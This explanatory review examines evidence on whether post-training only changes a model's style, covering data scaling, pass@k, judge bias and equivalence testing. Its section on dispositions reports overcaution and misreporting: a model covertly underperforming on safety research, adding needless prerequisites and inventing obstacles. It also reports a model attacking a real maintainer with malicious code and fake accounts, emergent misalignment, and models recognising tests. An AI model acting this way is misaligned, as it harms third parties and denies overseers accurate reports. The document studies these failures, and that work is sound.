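Raghavendra and colleagues also measured how accuracy changed as they trained Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral models on 100, 500, 1,000, 5,000 and 10,000 examples, or as many as each dataset had. The tasks were mathematics, coding, multi-step questions and following instructions. Accuracy *P* rose with the number of examples *D* roughly as a power law, *P* ∝ *D*^(1/*b*), so each doubling of the data multiplied accuracy by about the same factor. If *b* were 5, doubling the data would raise accuracy from 40% to about 46%. The curve must eventually flatten because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it showed no sign of levelling off after a few hundred examples. The trend was similar on GSM1k, a newer set of grade-school problems, so leaked test questions are an unlikely explanation.

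In this study, formatting errors had largely disappeared after 100 examples, while reasoning errors kept falling. To support the claim that reasoning drove the improvement, the team reports that total mistakes tracked reasoning mistakes more closely than formatting mistakes, with r² values of 0.98 and 0.93 respectively for Llama 3 8B on mathematics. This adds little support, because the comparison has only four versions of the model and most wrong answers to a mathematics problem contain a reasoning error anyway. The falling count of reasoning errors is better evidence, although GPT-4o labelled the errors and people might have drawn the line between the categories elsewhere.

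Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that, under their version of the hypothesis, which is based on task complexity, a model needs little information to reach a high score, though not necessarily the best possible one. They brought Olmo3-32B to 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 151 kilobytes, the size of a photograph, and much longer programs raised the score very little.

The reply succeeds against the claim that Raghavendra's team set out to test, that a small number of examples can "saturate" performance. *LIMA* made only the weaker claim that a small set could be enough to tune a model. But the reply doesn't justify inferring from a near-tie that post-training is superficial. A developer who wants to skip most of post-training needs to know how large the remaining gap is, and a model with 78.4% accuracy still gets more than a fifth of these problems wrong.

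Two projects from 2025, LIMO and s1, applied *LIMA*'s approach to harder mathematics, using about 1,000 worked solutions each. Vergara-Browne and colleagues cite both as evidence that adapting a model takes remarkably little data. But both started from a version of Qwen2.5 that had already been post-trained. They show that a further round of training may need little data, but not that a base model could become a good reasoner with so little. A long worked solution from a stronger model can also demonstrate how to plan, check and backtrack, not just what format to use.

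### Teaching a model new facts

The claim that post-training adds no knowledge is easy to refute if it means that post-training can't add any. Raghavendra's team trained Llama 3 8B directly on their 100 news events from after its pretraining data, with a question as the prompt and the event and answer as the response. They did the same with a version they had first trained on multi-step questions. They then left the facts out of training and put the relevant event in the prompt instead.

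| Model | Questions | No new facts | Trained on the facts | Fact in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Direct | 8% | 65% | 49% |
| Base | Multi-step | 12% | 37% | 34% |
| Trained on multi-step questions | Direct | 32% | 81% | 86% |
| Trained on multi-step questions | Multi-step | 27% | 55% | 71% |

The direct questions were the same ones used in training, so success on them may only show memorisation. The multi-step questions are a better test because a model had to recall the new fact and connect it with something it already knew. For example, one event was that Miley Cyrus had the most-streamed song of 2023 on Spotify, and the question asked for the father of the artist with that song. The base model's score on the multi-step questions tripled after training on the facts.

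Whether post-training adds knowledge therefore depends on what a developer puts in the data. This is consistent with *LIMA*, which says that a model learns "almost entirely" during pretraining, so it could still learn a hundred news items afterward.

In the last column, the base model got only 49% of the direct questions right even with the relevant event in its prompt. The fact was available to it, so its low score must partly reflect trouble with answering questions. Testers can use this condition as a control. If a base model often fails when the answer is in its prompt, its ordinary score understates its knowledge, and the gap between its score and the post-trained model's overstates what post-training added. Worked examples in the prompt should reduce the problem.

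### What pass@k measures

Researchers test capability over many attempts with pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy.

Take a test with two problems and a model before and after reinforcement learning. The percentages under each problem are the invented chances of solving it in one attempt:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | pass@1 | pass@50 |
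|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 10% | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| After | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's accuracy but left it unable to solve one problem, so the trained model does much better with one attempt per problem and worse with 50.

In practice, testers don't know the true chances. They draw *n* answers to a problem, count the *c* correct ones, and calculate the probability that a random selection of *k* answers would include at least one of them:

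pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

Here C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* answers from *n*. If 2 of 10 answers are correct, pass@3 is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The tester then averages pass@*k* over all the problems.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to test whether reinforcement learning lets a model solve problems that its base model can't. They compared base and trained versions of open models with up to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, coding and questions about images. The trained models did clearly better with one attempt, but the base models caught up with tens or hundreds of attempts and usually overtook them. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about nine points higher than its trained version with 128 attempts. A smaller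 base model solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems at least once, while its trained version solved 19, all among those 23.

Their controlled experiment gives a more mixed picture than these headline results. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 problems from a set called Omni-MATH, then tested it on 821 others and on MATH500, a standard benchmark. The results below are for one common training algorithm, GRPO:

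| Model | Omni-MATH: pass@1 | Omni-MATH: pass@256 | MATH500: pass@1 | MATH500: pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 training steps | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
| 300 training steps | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 training steps | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

After 150 training steps, the trained model and the base model solved nearly the same share of problems when given 256 attempts at each. Yue and colleagues tested six algorithms. All six scored higher than the base model on MATH500 and three did on Omni-MATH, but by at most 1.2 points, and MATH500 left almost no room for improvement at that number of attempts. The effect of further training was clearer, as the Omni-MATH score at 256 attempts fell from 68.3% to 63.9% while single-attempt accuracy kept rising.

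With so many attempts, a model may also reach the right number by luck. The team read the base model's solutions to the hardest problems it had answered correctly and found at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems on GSM8K and 5 of 6 on AIME, leaving out one unclear case. Yet one of the two AIME solutions they print as correct isn't sound. In a problem about what 900 residents own, the model writes 1,924 for a total that should be 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The errors cancel, giving the correct answer of 73. Coding results are less vulnerable to luck, because a program is unlikely to pass a full set of tests by accident, and they showed much the same pattern.

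Yue and colleagues found a different result for distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's written-out reasoning. A distilled 7-billion-parameter model scored well above its base model at every number of attempts tested, so by this measure distillation extended what the model could do. The test can therefore support the hypothesis for one stage of post-training and count against it for another.

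### The dispute in 2026

Newer work has mostly confirmed that reinforcement learning makes models more reliable at things they could already sometimes do. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics, which raised its single-attempt accuracy on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model nearly always began with the word "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word raised its accuracy to 13.2%, about a third of the gain from training. "Alright" contains no mathematical information, so it must have prompted the base model to use an approach it already had.

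The rest of the gain required tokens from the trained model. Zhang and colleagues generated solutions with the base model but used the trained model's choice wherever the two models ranked different tokens first, at about 4% of positions. This brought accuracy to 18.4%, compared with 14.7% when they used the base model's own top-ranked token at such positions. With 256 attempts per problem, the combination solved 67.5% of the problems and the trained model 61.4%, which suggests that training had removed some variety that was useful for hard problems. However, the combination used more computation per attempt because it ran both models at every step.

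Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 released models trained with reinforcement learning and separated their gains into three parts:

- *Finishing* is giving an answer before the token limit cuts the model off.
- *Reliability* is being right more often once it has finished.
- *Reach* is solving problems on which the starting model finished all eight attempts and got every one wrong, minus the same count in the other direction.

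When the limit was 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, finishing within it accounted for 82% of the change. Raising the limit often closed the gap between the starting and trained models. On the problems where training had helped most at 4,000 tokens, the trained models scored 68% and the starting models 44% at that limit. When Yang allowed the starting models 64,000 tokens, their accuracy rose to 80%. A tester who cuts both models off at the same point may therefore mistake long-windedness for a lack of ability.

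For sixteen of the models, the starting model usually finished within the limit used in training. All sixteen became more reliable on physics problems, by 3.2 points on average. Reach never exceeded 2.1 points on any of the four test sets. Yang also checked 121 physics problems that only the trained model had solved at first. The starting model solved 87 of them when it had 56 more attempts. For another 22, the trained model was no longer the only one to succeed when Yang generated the answers again. Of the rest, 9 were due to the form of the answer and only 3 reflected a real difference in physics.

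These are strong results about reinforcement learning, but they cover only part of post-training. The starting models could already reason at length, and several had learned to do so from a stronger model. Any new capabilities added by that earlier training would count as part of the starting point in Yang's comparison. The definition of reach is also strict, because it excludes any problem on which the starting model ran out of tokens even once.

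The opposing case starts from the fact that the usual method teaches a model nothing from problems it fails on every attempt, because there is no success to reinforce. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) accepts that standard training tends to stay within the base model's range for this reason, but argues that a suitable curriculum, or planned sequence of problems, can take a model beyond it. Yang also mentions earlier work in which much longer training reportedly enlarged the set of problems a model could solve. In Yang's own tests, however, the physics gain of ProRL v2, a model trained this way, came entirely from finishing more often at its training limit.

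The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the two sides. Reinforcement learning may mainly sharpen a model's choices on problems it can already solve, yet produce new behaviour on problems at the edge of its ability. This is plausible, but *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) describes the findings as mixed and inconclusive across tasks. The models that Yue, Zhang, Yang and their colleagues measured also had at most 32 billion parameters, so a larger model with much more reinforcement learning could behave differently. To compare two particular models, a tester can plot the full pass@*k* curve for each with generous token limits, then read the solutions to the problems that only one of them solved.

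## Testing dispositions

One success in many attempts can show that a model has a capability, but a disposition appears only as a pattern of behavior across situations, including when a user pushes back, a conversation runs long or the model's actions have consequences. A judge's high rating of a single answer is therefore very little evidence of how the model behaves in other situations.

Occasional bad behaviour is easy to miss. A model that misbehaves in one situation in twenty has a 21% chance of getting through 30 test situations without a failure. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered such behaviour in 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of AISI's 43 runs of a cybersecurity exercise, the model Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the exercise that affected real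 people and organisations. At that rate, a tester who ran the exercise once would have about a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong. With five runs, the chance would still be 31%.

### What the supporting experiments measured

Zhou and colleagues tested LIMA on 30 sensitive prompts. It responded safely to 18 of the 20 without malicious intent and 6 of the 10 with it, or 80% overall. LIMA refused outright to give a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to respond unsafely when the malicious intent was only implied.

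Ten prompts are too few to estimate a rate precisely. A model that responds safely to 6 of 10 could have a true rate from about 30% to over 80%. Each prompt also got only one answer, with tokens drawn partly at random, so a second run might have given a different score. It is also unclear whether the 13 examples of declined requests in LIMA's training data caused the safe responses, because the team didn't test a version trained without them. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Llama-2-7B on *LIMA*'s examples, its answers to harmful requests got worse.

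Lin and colleagues tested safety on a larger scale, with 200 harmful prompts. These are ChatGPT's safety ratings for Llama-2-7B, with GPT-4's helpfulness ratings on the ordinary prompts for comparison, both out of 5:

| Version of Llama-2-7B | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Base, question-and-answer template only | 1.57 | 3.05 |
| Base, plain sample answers | 1.97 | 3.32 |
| Base, URIAL with three samples | 4.29 | 4.22 |
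| Base, URIAL with eight samples | 4.97 | 4.08 |
| Meta's chat version | 5.00 | 4.10 |

URIAL's three samples include one refusal, and the version with eight samples adds another on safety. But a base model may not need an example of refusal. Llama-2-70B scored 4.88 with the description of an assistant and only the sample about renewable energy, up from 1.50 with the bare template. One version of GPT-4 scored 4.74 on the same prompts.

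This is strong evidence that refusals are easy to elicit. A base model's pretraining data contains many refusals, and about a thousand tokens or fewer are enough to make the model produce them when a request is plainly harmful. The result also counts against the idea that a model needs extensive post-training to recognise such requests.

The average doesn't show how often the prompted model failed. A score of 4.29 could mean that most answers were slightly imperfect, or that about 18% got the lowest rating and the rest got the highest, which would be a very different disposition. Because every model ran at temperature 0, the test also couldn't detect a harmful answer that a model would give one time in twenty under ordinary sampling. Lin and colleagues provided only one case study of longer conversations. None of the prompts gave a model tools, so the scores don't show what it would do when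 a harmful step was the easiest way to finish a task.

### How far into an answer safety training reaches

A refusal may not reflect a general tendency to avoid harm. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared base and post-trained versions of Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B on 330 harmful requests. The two versions' predictions differed most over the first few tokens of an answer and much less after that.

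Those first tokens were also highly uniform. The post-trained Llama model began its answer with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96% of the time. When Qi and colleagues began the base model's answer with a refusal like these, the share of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16%, depending on the wording. For Gemma's base model, it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%. Text that opens with a refusal usually continues as one, and a model can learn that pattern from pretraining alone.

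Conversely, the post-trained models were much more likely to continue an answer harmfully once it had begun without a refusal, because their safety training had mostly affected how they began their answers.

Qi and colleagues trace this to the training data and the rewards. People who write examples for supervised fine-tuning rarely write an answer that begins to comply with a harmful request and then stops. In RLHF, the model being trained writes the answers that the reward model scores. If nearly all of those answers open with a refusal, the model is rarely penalised for how it would continue after a compliant opening.

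This supports the hypothesis in one respect, because a change in a few tokens produced a large change in measured safety. But those tokens determine whether the user gets dangerous help, so the finding is less relevant to the style claim than to the weak form of the disposition claim, which says that new tendencies hold only in ordinary use.

Later work suggests that shallowness depends on how developers train the model. Qi and colleagues themselves added training examples in which an answer starts badly and then turns into a refusal, and training then affected more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the order of training. Its method suppressed unsafe text more strongly than standard DPO at virtually every position. Between the 20th and 100th tokens, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. A tester who finds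 that one developer's refusals are a few tokens deep therefore can't assume the same of another's.

A model's internal state may contain signs of harmfulness that its behaviour does not reflect. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that these signs grew clearer as a harmful answer got longer. They were easy to detect at the marker that opens an assistant's turn, but weak in the tokens of the answer itself. Post-training did not necessarily create them, since Chen and colleagues got a base model to refuse by retraining only its output layer.

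### Which stage sets a model's stances?

Besides refusal, dispositions include the positions a model takes on contested questions, such as whether to stop immigration. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked these positions in *Value Drifts*. They wrote 550 such questions on 11 topics, had each model answer every question five times, and used GPT-4o to classify each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed. Two of the researchers checked 100 classifications and agreed with 92% of them.

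They applied this test to base versions of Llama 3 and Qwen3 with 3 to 8 billion parameters, then repeated it at intervals throughout post-training. Supervised fine-tuning changed the models' answers quickly. Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 38 percentage points, nearly all of it in the first 9% of the training steps. When they trained the same base model on Alpaca's examples, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 1 point and that of a supportive answer by 15.

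The models' stances on immigration followed those in their training data. Bhatia and colleagues classified 72% of the relevant WildChat examples as neutral and 67% of the Alpaca ones as supportive. Developers had assembled both datasets to teach instruction following, not a position on immigration.

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that preference optimisation then changes these stances little or not at all, but some of their results don't fit that conclusion. With one popular preference dataset, PPO, the usual algorithm for RLHF, raised support for action on climate change by 20 points, and SimPO, a simpler relative of DPO, raised it by 27. Both shifts are larger than the 15-point shift that Bhatia and colleagues count as an effect of fine-tuning on Alpaca. On abortion, the largest change under any of the three algorithms was 13 points.

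But their explanation for the smaller shifts is convincing. In standard preference data, the chosen and rejected answers differ mostly in wording, tone and length, and seldom in the position they take. The team therefore generated 9,453 pairs in which the two answers took opposite sides. When they marked the supportive answers as preferred, DPO raised support on immigration by 53 points and SimPO by 15, while PPO had almost no effect. Preference optimisation can therefore change a model's stances a great deal, depending on the data and the algorithm. A 2026 post by Engels and colleagues, which Bhatia's team cites, reports that supervised fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini models.

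The speed of the change fits the hypothesis's claim that models need little post-training. But two models that began with identical weights gave different answers to political questions after training, which counts against the hypothesis because reformatting the answers would not remove that difference. A judge asked only which answer was more helpful could easily score them equally.

The experiment measured what models said about an issue, not what they did. It also gave the base models only the word "Response:" after each question. Some of the measured change may therefore come from the base models' difficulty answering at all, which a fuller in-context prompt would have reduced.

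### Narrow training and broad changes in conduct

Emergent misalignment is the clearest example of a small amount of fine-tuning changing more than a model's style. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked the model about subjects unrelated to coding, it sometimes gave harmful advice or said that AI should enslave humans.

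They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but this time the user asked for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as a computer security class. That model didn't show the broad change. Since the code was the same in both cases, the coding format can't explain the result. The two datasets differed in whether the answers deceived the user.

The six thousand examples are more than *LIMA* used but far fewer than a developer uses in full post-training, and they all cover one narrow task. Someone who counted examples or subjects would have expected a small effect limited to that task, and testing the model only on coding would have seemed to confirm this.

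The change in the behavior users see would go far beyond format even if fine-tuning only brought out a harmful character from pretraining, as a defender of the elicitation reading can argue.

The starting model was already an assistant, so the experiment also shows that later training can undo some of the effects of earlier training. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* studied such reversals in three settings: safety training, emergent misalignment and the sentiment of a model's text. In each, a model that had lost a trained tendency regained it faster than it had first learned it, so the earlier training had left a trace that no longer showed in the model's behaviour.

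### Two cases from 2026

In November 2026, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some AI safety research without telling the researchers. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's account of how staff noticed. Astra added unnecessary prerequisites, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused.

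OpenAI then built pairs of coding tasks. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, a Chinese news report on the study, reports that the two versions in each pair had technically the same code and differed only in names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme under the safety framing and about 16% under the capability framing. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap.

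Outright refusals explained little of the gap, which was still 5 points after OpenAI excluded them. It shrank to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every run in which Astra's written reasoning contained even a brief ethical doubt. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was underperforming strategically. The failure was in the reporting, because if Astra had openly declined part of a task, the researchers would have known what remained to be done.

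The second case is the incident behind the 43 runs. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (AISI, 2026) describes how Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project unrelated to the exercise and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The attempt caused no real-world harm.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the episode in a simulation. On long tasks, a program periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The team edited that summary to include as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. They then either let the model continue the task or asked it whether attacking would be harmful and out of bounds.

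With about four edits, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds. But when it carried on with the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 edits. Adding a section to the summary that told it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 samples. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked.

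The size of that gap depends partly on the question. When the team asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in just three models. Even so, a judge would have scored Mythos 5's answers about harm highly, and those scores would not have predicted how it acted. Its answers showed that it could recognise the harm, so testing its knowledge would not have exposed the problem.

Neither case tests the superficial alignment hypothesis directly, because every model was fully post-trained and nobody compared it with its base model or a lightly tuned version. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over less well to long, difficult tasks than to direct questions, but they didn't have enough information about its training to check. OpenAI's study comes a little closer, because it found that Astra's gap between safety and capability tasks appeared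 during post-training. The gap grew from almost nothing to 6 points during reinforcement learning, though OpenAI hasn't established the cause. In both cases, fluent answers didn't reliably come with good conduct, so neither can be used to measure the other.

### Designing a direct test

A direct test would compare versions of one model that differ only in how much post-training they have had. The first is a base model checkpoint saved before any instruction data entered pretraining, given a good in-context prompt. The second is the same base model tuned on about a thousand examples, including some that call for refusing or admitting ignorance. The third is the fully post-trained model. Checkpoints from after supervised fine-tuning and after preference optimisation would help show which stage produced any difference. All versions should get the same description of how an assistant should behave,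 the same tools and the same token budget.

The situations need to give each tendency a chance to show itself, and to catch too much of it as well as too little:

| Situation | What the tester varies | What the tester counts |
|---|---|---|
| A harmful request | Whether the user states the bad purpose or implies it, with harmless requests in similar words | Harmful help and needless refusals |
| A question with a missing detail | Whether the model has enough information to answer | Confident guesses and needless admissions of ignorance |
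| A long conversation | When an instruction becomes relevant, and how hard the user pushes against it | How often the model still follows it |
| A task with tools | Whether the easiest route breaks the user's limits | Each step towards the forbidden route |
| Work the model may object to | The stated purpose of otherwise identical work | The work done, and whether the model reports what it left out |

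Long tasks need particular attention in testing. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed new kinds of failure that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI paused access until it had built new tests and safeguards.

The tester should run each situation several times, at the settings that users will have. For a fixed number of runs, 100 situations with ten runs each are more informative than ten situations with 100 runs each, because runs of the same situation tend to be similar. The tester should publish the failure rate for every situation as well as the average, since the average doesn't distinguish a model that fails 5% of the time in every situation from one that always fails in 5% of situations.

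Where possible, the score should come from a record of what the model did, such as the files it changed. The tester can also pause a separate copy of each run and ask the model whether the next step would be harmful. This helps distinguish missing knowledge from a bad disposition.

A model can look well behaved because it is incompetent. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises and recorded five stages, from investigating an outside target to trying to deliver malicious code to it. Mythos 5 reached the last stage in 60% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. When GPT-5.5 stopped short, the reasons it wrote down were mostly practical obstacles, whereas several other models mostly cited harm or the limits of the task. A prompted base model might reach the last stage even less often because it loses track of a long task. The tester therefore has to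 count early steps as well as completed acts, and include harmless tasks of the same difficulty to check that each version could have finished.

A model may also behave well because it has recognised the test. Anthropic's models newer than Mythos 5 attacked far less often in these exercises, but they were also much more likely to identify the exercises as tests of alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the drop in attacks to better alignment. Post-training could affect this awareness too, so a direct test should report it for each version.

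If the prompted base model behaved like the fully post-trained one in all these situations, that would be strong evidence that the dispositions post-training adds are easy to reproduce. If it matched the post-trained model on plainly harmful requests but did worse in long conversations and tasks with tools, URIAL's safety scores would be accurate but cover only the easy part of the problem. If every version failed in the same situations, the dispositions that post-training adds would be fragile. The fully post-trained model could also do worse in some situations, as Astra did on safety research, and a test that looked only for improvements would miss that.

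Two studies have each carried out part of this design. Chen and colleagues compared the right versions of a model but tested conduct only through harmful requests and toxic language. Bhatia and colleagues followed models through the stages of post-training but recorded only the positions the models stated. A tester could go further by running simulated tasks on the Olmo 3 checkpoints.

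## Deciding whether a near-tie shows equivalence

An LLM judge can make a lightly tuned model look level with a better, fully post-trained one in two ways. The judge may be insensitive to real differences between answers, which pulls the win rate towards 50% whichever model is better. It may also favour a particular style, which raises the lightly tuned model's win rate if that model has learned the style. Both biases can hide a gap, but insensitivity can reverse it only by chance, while favouritism can reverse it consistently.

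### How 161 errors become a three-point gap

The numbers in this example are invented. Two models with the same style answer AlpacaEval's 805 prompts. On 80% of the prompts, their answers are equally good. On the other 20%, or 161 prompts, one model is right and the other makes a serious error. The judge picks the right answer 65% of the time on those 161 prompts and tosses a coin on the rest. The weaker model's expected win rate is:

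0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.47, or 47%

Over 805 comparisons, the standard error of a win rate near 50% is √(0.25 / 805), or about 1.8 percentage points. The 3-point gap is 1.7 standard errors, short of the 1.96 needed for significance at the 5% level. A judge that always detected the error would have given the weaker model a 40% win rate.

Now suppose the weaker model has a slightly more appealing style, which raises its chance of winning by 5 points on every prompt:

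0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.40 = 0.52, or 52%

The weaker model now leads, although it still makes all 161 errors. In this example, any style advantage above 3 points reverses the ranking.

An accuracy of 65% is realistic for older judges. *JudgeBench* (2024) comes close to the shared-style case because the right and wrong answers in each pair come from the same model and have nearly the same average length (562 and 561 tokens). When Norman and colleagues ran GPT-4o on these pairs in 2026, it chose the right answer about two-thirds of the time. Their best judges exceeded 95%, and with a 95% accurate judge, the weaker model in the example would win only 41% of comparisons. A near-tie is therefore much better evidence of equivalence when the judge is that accurate.

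Scoring answers one at a time can be even less sensitive, because the scores cluster near the top of the scale. In *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025), 12 judges scored each answer in a pair from 1 to 5. In only about half of the pairs did the best judge give a higher score to the answer that GPT-4 preferred.

### Which models does favouritism help?

A judge may favour models tuned on its own output, as AlpacaEval's maintainers warn. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) tuned base models on 30,000 answers from GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash or Llama 3.3 70B, then had those three models judge the tuned ones. For each model tuned on a judge's answers, they measured how far that judge's win rate for the model exceeded the average of two judges' win rates for it.

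Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini typically scored 23.6% higher with their own teacher as judge than their average across the two judges. If that average was 40%, a student would typically score about 49% with its own teacher and about 31% with the other judge. But there was almost no favouritism between GPT-4o and Llama.

The effect also depended on how the student learned. It was 23.6% for supervised fine-tuning, 5.2% for DPO and −2.7% for in-context learning with four sample answers. Favouritism towards a judge's own students is therefore a weak objection to URIAL, which only prompts the base model, and to *LIMA*, whose examples came mostly from people. It is a stronger objection to results from a model tuned on the judge's output, though the size of the effect with a thousand such examples is uncertain.

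Li and colleagues then had another model rewrite the answers to remove their style. This roughly halved the favouritism between GPT and Gemini, from 17.5% to 9.0%, but reduced it only from 18.8% to 14.6% between Llama and Gemini. Rewriting answers in plain prose helps, but a tester should also choose a judge unrelated to the source of the training data.

### When bias hides a good lightly tuned model

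Most of the judges in Soumik's tests preferred markdown to plain prose with the same content, so a model tuned on plainly written answers can lose comparisons because of formatting alone. Suppose its answers are as good as its opponent's, but the judge's preference for markdown lowers its win rate from 50% to 45%. Over 805 comparisons, that is 2.8 standard errors below 50%. A tester could then report a statistically significant benefit from full post-training, even though the difference came entirely from headings and bullet points.

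Length bias can also run in either direction. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, found that GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padded answers, while five judges from 2026 punished them. Padding the better answer caused each of the five to wrongly change its verdict at a rate clearly more than 5 percentage points above chance. Judges like these would make a wordy model look worse than it is, whether it was lightly tuned or fully post-trained. A tester can't infer the direction of a new judge's bias from studies of older judges.

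### No significant difference is not equivalence

In the 47% example, a test with 805 prompts would detect the gap only about 40% of the time, and a test with 100 prompts would detect it about 9% of the time. If "no significant difference" counted as equivalence, a tester could declare almost any two models equivalent by collecting less data.

An equivalence test instead requires the tester to demonstrate that any difference is small. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses the standard procedure, two one-sided tests:

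1. Before seeing the results, set an equivalence margin *m*, the largest difference that would be negligible.
2. Test at the 5% level whether the true win rate is above 50% − *m*.
3. Test at the 5% level whether it is below 50% + *m*.
4. Conclude that the models are equivalent only if both tests succeed.

The equivalence test passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin. For a win rate of 47% on 805 prompts, that interval runs from 44.1% to 49.9%. With a margin of 5 points, it would have to stay between 45% and 55%, so the test fails. The usual 95% interval includes 50%, so the tester has shown neither a difference nor equivalence.

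Such inconclusive results are common. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined 1,707 comparisons between models and versions compressed to use less memory. At a margin of 2 points, about 71% showed neither equivalence nor a detectable difference. Singh also audited 16 published claims that compression had done little or no harm, and none had a numerical margin set in advance.

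A difference can also be detectable and still negligible. *NOLLI* (2026), a puzzle benchmark in Korean and English, tested whether each model's scores in the two languages were equivalent within a margin of 10 points. All 12 models that scored above the floor passed, although four of them had detectable differences of up to 4.8 points.

Narrow margins need a lot of data. If two models truly tie, the number of prompts needed for an 80% chance of passing is:

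*n* = ((1.645 + 1.282) × 0.5 / *m*)²

This gives about 860 prompts for a margin of 5 points and 5,400 for 2 points. (Singh's tables use 0.842 in place of 1.282, which is too small when the true difference is zero, so they understate the required numbers.)

The margin also needs a justification. The translation study used 3 points on a 100-point scale because this was about a fifth of a standard deviation and less than annotators usually disagree. That is a reasonable limit for differences raters would hardly notice, but a test of the superficial alignment hypothesis should base its margin on how many extra errors would matter to users.

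### From win rates to errors

As in the judge audit, serious errors by one model on a share *e* of prompts move the win rate from 50% by *e* × (*s* − 50%), where *s* is the judge's accuracy on those prompts. Dividing a win-rate margin by (*s* − 50%) therefore gives the margin in errors:

| Judge's accuracy | Extra errors that a 5-point win-rate margin allows | Win-rate margin for 5% extra errors | Prompts needed for that margin |
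|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 33% of prompts | 0.75 points | 38,000 |
| 80% | 17% | 1.5 points | 9,500 |
| 95% | 11% | 2.25 points | 4,200 |
| 100% | 10% | 2.5 points | 3,400 |

With a 65%-accurate judge, two models can pass an equivalence test with a 5-point margin even if one makes serious errors on almost a third more of the prompts than the other. Even with a perfect judge, the test needs thousands of prompts, because picking randomly between equally good answers adds noise. Ground-truth benchmarks avoid that noise. If exactly one of the two models is right on 30% of the questions, about 1,000 questions are enough to test for a 5-point difference in accuracy.

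These margins limit only the net difference in scores, because questions that only one model gets right can offset those that only the other gets right. Singh found 145 comparisons in which the original and compressed models had identical accuracy, and in 128 of them the two models got different questions right. In the most extreme case, 17% of answers went from right to wrong and another 17% from wrong to right. A tester should report both the difference in scores and how often the two models disagree.

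A similar conversion works when a judge marks single answers as acceptable or not. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) convert a limit on the true failure rate into a limit on the judged failure rate. If a judge flags 80% of bad answers and 10% of sound ones, a true limit of 5% becomes a judged limit of 0.10 + (0.80 − 0.10) × 0.05, or 13.5%. They then make the judged limit stricter to allow for uncertainty about the judge's error rates. The method suits tests of dispositions, such as how often a model guesses when it should admit ignorance.

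### Correcting the judge with a labelled sample

A tester can measure insensitivity and favouritism together by having people who check the facts label a sample of the answer pairs. Let π be the share of prompts on which they prefer the lightly tuned model. Let *q*₁ be the chance that the judge agrees when they prefer that model, and *q*₀ the chance that it agrees when they prefer the other. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, gives an equation for the judged win rate *p* that can be rearranged as:

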